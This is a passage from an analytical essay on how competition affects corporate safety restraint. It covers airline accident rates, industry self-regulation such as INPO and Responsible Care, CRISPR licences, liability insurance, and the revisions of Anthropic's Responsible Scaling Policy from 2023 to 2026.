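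Less profitable airlines had higher accident rates. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared good and bad years at the same airline, so it does not simply reflect some airlines having better managers. It also varied with the airline's size. The table shows the estimated change in the accident rate when an airline's margin falls by one percentage point.

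| Size of airline | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up 2.0 to 2.8% | Up 4 to 8% |
| Medium | Up 0.4 to 1.8% | Up 1.9 to 2.7% |
| Large | Between down 0.2% and up 0.7% | Down 0.7 to 1.4% |

There are too few accidents to prove that small and large airlines differ, but the figures for incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident, do show a difference. However, airlines report incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more of them. That could be why large airlines appear to have fewer incidents when profits fall.

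For a small airline, a ten-point drop in margin would raise the accident rate by roughly 23 to 32%, enough to offset three or four years of the industry's improvement in safety. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. Either would explain how competition could strain the weakest firms while average safety kept improving.

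In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents were most likely at airlines close to their profit target, where a small cut in safety spending might be enough to reach it. These findings fit poorly with the idea that firms with little to lose take the most risk.

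Rose's sample also left out the commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft on short routes and expanded after 1978. They operated under looser rules than the large airlines and had a worse safety record. In 1995 the FAA required those flying scheduled services in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats to meet the same standards as the large airlines.

### Why airlines do not compete on safety

Airline executives often say that they do not compete on safety. Savage calls safety arguably the most important quality an airline offers, and finds that airlines rarely compete on it openly. In theory airlines should offer different levels of safety at different prices, but market failures leave the mainstream ones looking much the same.

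Certification sets a minimum safety standard, but passengers cannot see which airlines exceed it. The average airline in Rose's sample had a fatal accident about once every six years, so a traveller would need decades of records to tell a good airline from a mediocre one. An airline that advertised its safety would also remind people that flying can kill them.

The industry's other explanation, that crashes are too visible for any airline to dare cut corners, is only partly true. The economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that a fatal crash cost an American airline's shareholders only about 1% of the company's value. Lion Air was on the European Union's list of banned airlines from 2007 to 2016, but passengers in its home market evidently did not abandon it, because in 2011 it placed what was then the largest order in Boeing's history, for 230 aircraft worth $22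 billion.

A crash can also hurt airlines that had nothing to do with it but fly the same aircraft. Southwest had no MAX accident, but it had to stop flying 34 of the aircraft. Boeing's main rival, Airbus, gained ground, delivering 863 aircraft in 2019 while Boeing's deliveries fell to 380.

Airlines are the clearest case of firms that stopped competing over safety knowledge. In 1997 a White House commission called for the fatal accident rate to fall by 80% within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which studies accidents, identifies the changes that would prevent the most deaths and asks its members to adopt them voluntarily. By the FAA's measure, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The 7% yearly decline in Rose's data would have roughly halved the accident rate over ten years,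 so the improvement looks faster than the old trend. The two measures differ, though, and better cockpit warnings and newer aircraft would have produced part of the gain without CAST.

Since 2007 a second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), has looked for hazards before anyone is hurt. Airlines contribute flight-recorder data and confidential reports from their crews. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, pools them and removes the names, so an airline can compare itself with the industry without seeing any one rival's record. The FAA has agreed not to punish airlines or pilots based on the recorder data, except for crimes or deliberate acts. Airlines can therefore learn from their competitors' near misses without losing customers by reporting their own.

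From February 2009 to January 2025, accidents on US scheduled airlines killed two passengers. Researchers cannot tell how many lives data sharing saved, because pilot training became stricter and aircraft improved over the same years. Boeing belonged to CAST but did not share its doubts about MCAS. Sharing works best for hazards in aircraft already in service, where a solution helps everyone. A maker that reveals a problem with an aircraft it is still selling may lose orders to a rival.

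Safety data also has to reach someone who acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with a regional jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile of each other there, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation.

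## Which commitment devices have held, and why

American airlines kept sharing safety data through years of fierce competition on fares, because none of them lost customers by doing so. Other promises of caution collapsed soon after one firm decided to break them. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it costly or impossible for a firm to drop its restraint later. Four questions help to predict whether one will hold when a competitor appears:

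- Can others see a breach?
- What does a breach cost the firm that commits it?
- Does the device bind entrants as well as incumbents?
- Who can change or cancel it?

In the running example, two firms compete for an 80% share and launch at year 4.0, when the chance of disaster is 15%. Suppose they agree to wait until year 6.9, when a firm without competitors would launch, and that whichever firm launches first before then pays a penalty. Valued just before year 6.9, launching first is worth 55 and launching second is worth 20, so a penalty of 35 keeps both firms waiting. A penalty of 20 holds them only until year 5.4, when the risk is 10%. If a firm expects to escape the penalty half the time, the penalty needed to keep both waiting until year 6.9 doubles to 70.

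The table applies the four questions to five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Can others see a breach? | Cost of a breach | Binds entrants? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers' ban on broadcast advertising | Yes, at once | Public criticism | No | The distillers |
| Responsible Care, chemical industry, 1990s | Rarely | None in practice | Only those that join the trade association | The chemical makers |
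| INPO, nuclear power | Yes, through inspections | Higher premiums, managers' jobs, possibly a shutdown | Yes | The plant operators, with a regulator watching |
| Gene-editing licences | Sometimes | A lawsuit or loss of the licence | Yes, where the patents apply | The patent holder |
| Compulsory insurance | Partly, through the insurer | Higher premiums or no cover | Yes | The legislature |

### The distillers' advertising ban

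American distillers stopped advertising on the radio in 1936, three years after Prohibition ended, and extended the ban to television in 1948. Their trade body told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, that distillers had offered the radio ban as a conciliatory gesture when they were politically vulnerable. The ban limited how firms promoted a harmful product, not whether they sold it. It is still a useful case because it lasted for decades without being required by law, and the records show how it ended.

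Brewers and winemakers never joined the distillers' ban on television advertising. From 1970 to 1995 the distillers' share of the American alcohol market fell from 44% to 29%, while beer's rose from 45% to 59%, according to *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads*, a 1998 article in the magazine Regulation. Industry analysts blamed causes including healthier habits and stricter drink-driving laws, so the ban may have caused little of the decline. But a distiller with falling sales could see that its main competitors were free to advertise on television.

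In the autumn of 1995, executives at Seagram, one of the largest distillers, wrote a 27-page plan for abandoning the ban, starting quietly on cable and local stations. In March 1996 Seagram advertised whisky during a little-watched equestrian event, and in June it ran the same advertisement on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. The company told the Los Angeles Times (*Other News*, 1996) that the ban penalised spirits because beer and wine faced no restrictions. The paper reported in *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* that the company received about 100 calls from consumers, with mixed opinions. Other distillers followed, and on 7 November the board of the trade body, whose members sold about 90% of the country's spirits, voted unanimously to end the ban.

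Everyone could see the breach, but nobody had the power to punish it. The threat of a law had also weakened in May 1996, when the Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices. That ruling made it harder for legislators to replace the voluntary ban with a compulsory one. President Clinton condemned the distillers' decision, but in July 1997 the Federal Communications Commission split two to two on whether to investigate.

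Broadcasters held out longer than the distillers. ABC, CBS and Fox refused liquor advertisements, and NBC advised its stations to do the same. They had more to lose, because brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995 and an outcry over liquor advertisements might have led to restrictions on beer advertisements. NBC became the first network to give in, signing a deal with the drinks company Diageo in December 2001. It reversed the decision in March 2002, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*.

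The distillers' remaining advertising code is stronger in some respects. Since 2003 it has covered the beer and wine brands that members sell, and the trade body, DISCUS, has published reports on complaints. Three advisers from outside the industry break ties among its reviewers, according to MediaPost. The code still does not bind a brewer that sells no spirits.

### Responsible Care: a code nobody checked

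In the chemical industry, by contrast, outsiders could not easily see whether a company was keeping its promises. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required its members to take part.

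Members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required, for example, "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

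*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using emissions reports from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products. Companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with. If the programme had worked through shame, shared values or exchanged know-how, members should have improved faster than other firms. They did not, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly.

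King and Lenox are cautious about members' slower improvement, because it disappears when they compare each company only with its own record. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study did not cover accidents, the danger that prompted the programme. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so non-members were improving too, perhaps because the programme drew public attention to them.

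A weak code may even reduce the pressure on the worst firms. When every member can display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, which gives careless companies a reason to join. Gunningham (1994) had already pointed to the programme's collective-action weaknesses in *Policing Pollution*, meaning that each firm benefits from the industry's reputation whether or not it does its share.

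The association later added enforcement that the code had lacked. By 2002 it had a compulsory security programme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, said the later programme included mandatory compliance and auditing. King and Lenox's results cover only the years before these changes.

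### INPO: inspections with consequences

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another, because they feared that another accident anywhere would close all their plants. One chief executive told his peers that each licence holder was "a hostage of every other licensee". Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, from that phrase.

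According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works through repeated inspections. Every two years, about 20 inspectors spend two weeks preparing and then two weeks at each site. A third of them are permanent staff, and the rest are on loan from other nuclear companies. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 must explain it there.

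The plants' owners insure one another against damage and lost output through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges lower premiums to sites with better INPO grades. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally strict oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover. No owner had left by the time of the commission's report. New owners need insurance, so the arrangement also applies to entrants.

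The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) showed its strength at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems, including employees sleeping on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response, and INPO's concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, to shut the plant. When the company proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

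INPO needed secrecy as well as penalties. At first it sent its inspection reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers, but chief executives worried about the risks of frank criticism, and the inspectors softened their language. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, argued that this made discussions more candid (Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). INPO still alerts the NRC to serious problems, so owners cannot use the secrecy to hide them from the regulator.

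American plants ran more reliably in the following decades. They produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, and unplanned shutdowns became rarer. The improvement was not all due to INPO, because the NRC also became stricter after 1979 and better operators took over more of the plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded inspector can be impartial.

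The failure of a voluntary programme in finance suggests that INPO depends on the threat of the whole nuclear industry being closed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest American investment banks assess their own risks. It ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged their mortgage investments, and the commission's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". Taylor and Wolak argue that bankers had less reason than nuclear operators to police one another. The public could close every nuclear plant after one accident because a country can generate electricity without them, but no government would close all the banks.

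### Reactors in a competitive market

INPO began among companies that hardly competed. Most were regional utilities whose prices the government set to cover their costs, so a company didn't win customers from others by being careless. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with those that stayed under price regulation.

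Safety did not deteriorate at the sold reactors and may have improved. They had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The improvement is still notable because the reactors also produced more electricity, and a reactor that runs more has more chances to go wrong.

Hausman attributes the result to the cost of shutting down. Taylor and Wolak put a reactor's running costs at about $15 per megawatt-hour and typical market prices at $50 to $60. At $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $960,000 a day above its running costs, so a two-week safety shutdown costs its owner more than $13 million. Under the old rules, customers would probably have borne much of that loss. Competition therefore made these owners more careful, the opposite of its effect on the banks in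 the nineteenth-century towns. Nuclear plants were already among the cheapest sources of power once built, so new competitors did not take away their sales, and selling at market prices made staying open more valuable.

The same prices can also give an owner a reason to postpone a necessary shutdown. In the summer of 2011, wholesale prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $3 million in an hour, as much as in three ordinary days. Taylor and Wolak warn that such prices could encourage owners to keep a reactor running when its safety is in doubt, especially as plants age. Under price regulation, the owner would gain nothing by taking that risk.

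Hausman cautions that no data can show directly whether the chance of a catastrophe changed, and that an owner about to close a plant may skip repairs because it has few future profits to protect. Hausman also notes that the incentive to avoid shutdowns works only if the NRC is willing to order them, so competition did not replace the regulator. The sales show that INPO's restraint survived new owners and market prices while a strict regulator remained.

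### Licences that forbid certain uses

A firm or institute that controls something every competitor needs can impose restraint without asking them to agree. The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre, holds patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In 2016 it licensed them to the seed company Monsanto for use in farming. The licence forbids using the tool for gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. It also forbids making sterile seeds, which farmers would have to buy again every year, and developing commercial tobacco. An earlier licence to the drug company Editas forbids changes to human embryos, eggs or sperm.

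*The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) lists the advantages of patent licences that prohibit certain uses. One patent holder can act without waiting for an industry to agree, a court can enforce the terms, and the holder can write penalties into the contract. An entrant needs the same licence as an incumbent. The Broad Institute sells no seeds or drugs, so a new seed company takes no sales from it and gives it no new reason to drop its prohibitions. It does give up some income, because companies pay less for a licence with limits.

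The prohibitions have cost the licence holders little so far. Rozen, explaining the Broad Institute's policy in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, noted that nobody had ever sold sterile seeds. Monsanto had already promised not to sell them, according to IFLScience's *Monsanto strikes deal to use CRISPR gene-editing technology in food*. That unilateral promise held, but no competitor had tested it by offering such seeds. A prohibition on something profitable would give a company more reason to challenge the patent or look for another tool.

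Patents also leave gaps:

- **Rival claims.** The University of California challenged the Broad Institute's patents, and a second owner could in principle have licensed what the first refused. Instead, the two sides converged. Caribou Biosciences' *Caribou Limited Use Label License*, from the Californian side of the dispute, also forbids gene drives and changes to the human germline. In farming, the Broad Institute and DuPont Pioneer combined their patents in one licence that kept the limits on gene drives and tobacco, Feedstuffs reported in *DuPont Pioneer, Broad Institute partner on CRISPR licensing in ag*.
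- **Borders and laboratories.** A patent applies only in the countries that grant it, and the Broad Institute lets academics use its tools without a written licence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court jailed him under criminal law, not patent law.
- **Expiry.** Patents usually last 20 years from filing, so the first CRISPR patents will run out in the 2030s. Guerrini and colleagues regard the limit as useful, because it gives governments time to write permanent rules.

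The patent holder can also change its policy. The Broad Institute still refuses to grant licenses for human germline editing, according to its page *Licensing gene editing systems*, but no outside body requires it to.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability applies to every firm that causes harm, including firms nobody had heard of when the rules were written. Its weakness is that a start-up cannot pay more than it owns, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance can fix this if the insurer charges according to risk. The table uses the earlier example of a start-up that would lose only 50 in a disaster, and assumes the disaster would also do 350 of damage to other people.

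| Insurance required | Launch (year) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Cover of 350 at a fixed premium of 22 | 0.8 | 39% |
| Cover of 150, premium based on risk | 4.6 | 12.5% |
| Cover of 350, premium based on risk | 6.9 | 6.25% |

When full insurance is priced by risk, the start-up behaves like the cautious lone firm. Launching immediately would bring a premium of 175, more than the whole product is worth, while waiting until year 6.9 lowers the premium to about 22. If the insurer instead charges 22 whatever the start-up does, the start-up gains almost nothing by waiting, and the insurer can expect to pay out about 137.

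American nuclear insurance has some of this weakness. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover the first part of the damage to the public, and reactor owners then share further costs up to a limit. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, calculated that premiums based on each reactor's risk would produce more safety than equal payments. An owner that pays the same as everyone else after an accident bears only a fraction of the cost of its own carelessness. But sharing the costs gives each owner a reason to worry about safety at the others' reactors, which helps explain why owners were willing to pay for INPO.

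Congress sets the limit on nuclear plant owners' liability and can change it. The cover available rose from $560 million to $9.3 billion, according to Riverkeeper (2011), an environmental group, which also argued that changes in plant ownership had since eroded the safeguards. The limit protects owners from costs above it after a very large accident, the kind for which restraint matters most.

Insurance also works only if an insurer can estimate the risk and afford the loss. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, a Senate committee asked researchers how much pollution cover the market could supply to offshore drillers (King 2010, *Liability and Financial Responsibility Issues Related to Offshore Oil Production*). BP could pay enormous sums for the spill, but a small drilling company might have gone bankrupt. The risk is even harder to estimate for a new technology with no accident record.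 And liability cannot make a firm careful if its victims cannot trace the harm to it, as with much bad advice from chatbots.

### When a warning spurs a rival

Most of these devices need someone to reveal a danger, and competition also affects whether anyone does. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and helped others repair the flaws. The head of its competitor OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026) models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, where a warning about a dangerous capability also suggests that the company issuing it is ahead.

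In the model, a laboratory finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning helps defenders prevent an accident, but it also reaches a rival, which can keep to its schedule or speed up its research. Dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced laboratories, so in Ding's example 70% of laboratories with such proof are advanced. Speeding up adds 10 to the rival's payoff if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. Once the rival knows the danger is real, speeding up also subtracts 6. The rival therefore speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced.

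An advanced laboratory loses 3 when the rival speeds up, and a less advanced one loses 1, so advanced laboratories keep quiet more often. If the rival always sped up after a warning, too few advanced laboratories would issue warnings for speeding up to be worthwhile. If it never did, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and speeding up would be worthwhile. The rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings.

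The table shows the effect of increasing the laboratory's benefit from a public warning. The lowest value, 0.75, is what the laboratory gains from a lower chance of an accident. Any benefit beyond that comes from an outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Without warnings, the chance of an accident is 3.6%.

| Benefit from a public warning | Advanced laboratories that report | Others that report | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
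|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 4, with a confidential channel as well | 31.3% | 32.6% | 8% | −0.159 |

Rewarding laboratories for warnings produces more of them but also makes the rival more likely to respond to each one by racing. Above a benefit of 4.95, the extra racing does more harm than the warnings prevent. Without outside rewards, a laboratory issues a warning only if the protection it gains outweighs the harm from the rival's reaction, so its warnings reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt both firms. Publicity makes this less certain, because a laboratory may then gain from a warning that does little for safety.

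A confidential channel lets the laboratory tell defenders without telling its rival. In Ding's example it reaches fewer defenders, so a confidential report is worth 3.75 to the laboratory, compared with 4 for a public warning. An advanced laboratory gains an extra 0.25 by warning publicly but loses 3 if the rival speeds up in response. It will therefore warn publicly only if the chance of that response is at most one in twelve. The rival therefore speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings, and both kinds of laboratory report more. Accident risk falls by only 0.16 percentage points, but that is more than six times the fall with public warnings alone.

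Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and no one has yet tested it against data. The result also depends on the rival still being able to catch up. If the leader were out of reach, news of its progress might discourage the rival instead. INPO's experience does support confidentiality, since its inspectors wrote more frankly once competitors could not read their reports. Such reports alert the people who can fix a hazard, but they do not show competitors whether a firm is keeping a promise to slow down.

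### Agreements among rivals, and whom they protect

A joint promise to delay a product restricts supply, as a cartel does. American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence of a ban on competitive bidding, which was that low prices would lead to unsafe structures. There are good reasons to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled that year.

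Antitrust law makes industry codes harder to enforce. King and Lenox note that it often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another, which is one reason Responsible Care relied on persuasion. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that oil executives would want assurances against antitrust claims before setting up an institute like INPO.

Firms can reduce the legal risk by leaving enforcement to someone else. King and Lenox recommend "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, who know enough to judge a firm and do not compete with it. For nuclear plants, the NRC and an insurer fill this role. A patent holder can license each company separately, so the companies do not need to agree with each other. The vaccine makers' 2020 pledge set a minimum standard of evidence and did not restrict prices or output. An agreement on how fast to develop a product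 would be harder to defend, because firms also compete on speed.

The other charge is that incumbents use safety rules to keep competitors out. The nineteenth-century capital requirement for new American banks did this, but it also made existing banks more careful. Protection does not guarantee caution, however. Taylor and Wolak describe how Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company, used its political connections to win favourable treatment and protection from competition. It made about $2 billion in excess profits, by one official estimate, and still took the excessive risks that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

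Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on its terms. A requirement that applies only to new firms favours old ones, even if it makes the industry safer. Insurance priced by risk charges old and new firms the same premium for the same risk. In the running example, the insured start-up launches at year 6.9 and its product is worth 37.5 today, the same as the lone firm's, so the rule delays the start-up without shutting it out. A fixed cost, such as a compulsory audit, burdens a small firm more than a large one, as does a rule that incumbents write around their own methods.

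A rule isn't bad just because a firm benefits from it. In April 1997, five months after they dropped their ban, the distillers asked President Clinton to bring brewers, winemakers and broadcasters together to write one advertising code for all alcohol. The distillers would have gained from any limit on beer advertising, but they were also right that a ban covering only spirits had left their biggest competitors free to advertise. The White House, the brewers and the winemakers did not support the idea.

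## AI developers' safety policies, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more capable AI models whenever its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors were doing. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, partly because its competitors had not accepted similar limits. American distillers gave up their advertising ban partly for a similar reason, since it never bound the brewers. Anthropic's rewritten policy required it to wait only in certain competitive situations. Less than seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of two rival companies agreed.

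### A promise and its revisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of its kind from an AI company. It required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards in place if a model reached a stated level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, and the next one it needed was ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

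| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between full rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to design the tests for each level before reaching the one below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the thefts that ASL-3 security must prevent |
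| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the unconditional pause with promises that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic may still pause when no rule requires it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust order outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for AI that automates AI research |

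Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic.

Most of the early changes were small, and Anthropic gave technical reasons for them. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and thought a longer interval would produce better tests than rushing. Version 2.2 is harder to judge. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new version also excluded other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. That may be right, but the company narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

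### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by listing problems with the original plan. The thresholds were vague. The company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models appear before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. This happened to some extent, but the uncertain results made a weak case for joint action.

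Governments had also moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had met the ASL-3 standard alone and at a reasonable cost, but it doubted it could do the same at higher levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the danger to the public from AI as a collective action problem because that danger depends on every developer. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful firms would set the pace, and the paused firm would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. It therefore separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it thought the whole industry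 should take, and said it could not commit to carrying out the second set alone.

Anthropic concedes in the same document that this situation "has not yet arisen", so no careless rival had forced it to change its rule. Google lowered its passing score for a chatbot after ChatGPT appeared, whereas Anthropic changed its rule because it expected to need the change. If Anthropic had relaxed the rule because it had learned that its product was safer, it should have been able to point to a lower estimate of the risk. Instead, it reported that it could no longer show the risk to be low. The change therefore looks like a response to competitive pressure that Anthropic expected.

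Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would never have had to pause. It rejected this less honest course because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, accepts this defence on balance because it prefers companies to be frank about their constraints rather than make promises they will not keep. But it objects that the new public reports rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and it fears that other companies will treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

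In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity expected some readers to be upset, as many had thought the company was binding itself with the policy. The employee argued that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair description of the policy's text, but it also means that the 2023 promise was a weak commitment device from the start, because it covered only one firm and that firm could amend it.

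Dropping the promise did not end Anthropic's restraint, since it restricted access to Mythos Preview less than two months later.

### When the current policy requires a delay

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the promises that replaced the unconditional pause. These promises bind Anthropic only while its rivals meet a stated condition.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
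|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and to delay until it can |
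| General upleveling | A competitor uses a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The scenarios leave out the case that most worried Anthropic, a close competitor with weak protections. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it has not promised to. One careless rival is enough to create this situation, because the second scenario requires strong evidence about every rival. If five competitors are close behind, and each has an independent 90% chance of being careful and able to prove it, the chance that all five meet the requirement is 59%.

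When Anthropic is in the lead, its promise lasts only as long as the lead does. In the running example, a firm with no rivals launches at year 6.9, when the chance of disaster is 6.25%. If the same firm waits only while it is ahead, and a rival will be ready at year 5, it stops waiting at year 5, when the chance is 11%. A firm in the lead also has the least to lose by waiting, so the promise requires restraint when it is easiest. The promise can still make a difference, because a profit-seeking leader would stop its safety work once the danger to itself was low enough, while Anthropic has promised to consider the danger to everyone.

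Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies, and when it doesn't know, it has no duty to delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms that pace together hold back until they catch a rival racing. The two rules give the same result when every firm can see what the others are doing. When firms can't see this, Anthropic's rule releases it from its promise to delay, while the firms in the model would keep waiting and might be cheated by a rival racing in secret.

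The two scenarios that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double both its expected rate and its fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of automated research. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a year at double the rate would bring roughly an 81-fold improvement.

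In July 2026, Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as reached if AI tools merely offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving overall progress level. This is sensible, since the threshold is meant to detect a runaway acceleration. But Anthropic, which would have to delay if the threshold were reached, also decides whether it has been, and has rewritten the definition twice in five months.

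The rewrite did make Anthropic easier to monitor. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. For some of these reports, it must hire outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. At least 200 employees see each unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously.

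Breaking Anthropic's safety policy still carries no fixed penalty. The chief executive and a senior safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but need not give advance notice.

A company that breaks its safety policy probably suffers most in hiring. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this is true, a company that abandoned its caution would lose some recruits to a more careful competitor. But Amodei is describing his own company, and the pressure disappears if every employer relaxes its policies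 at once.

### Measuring risk against rivals' models

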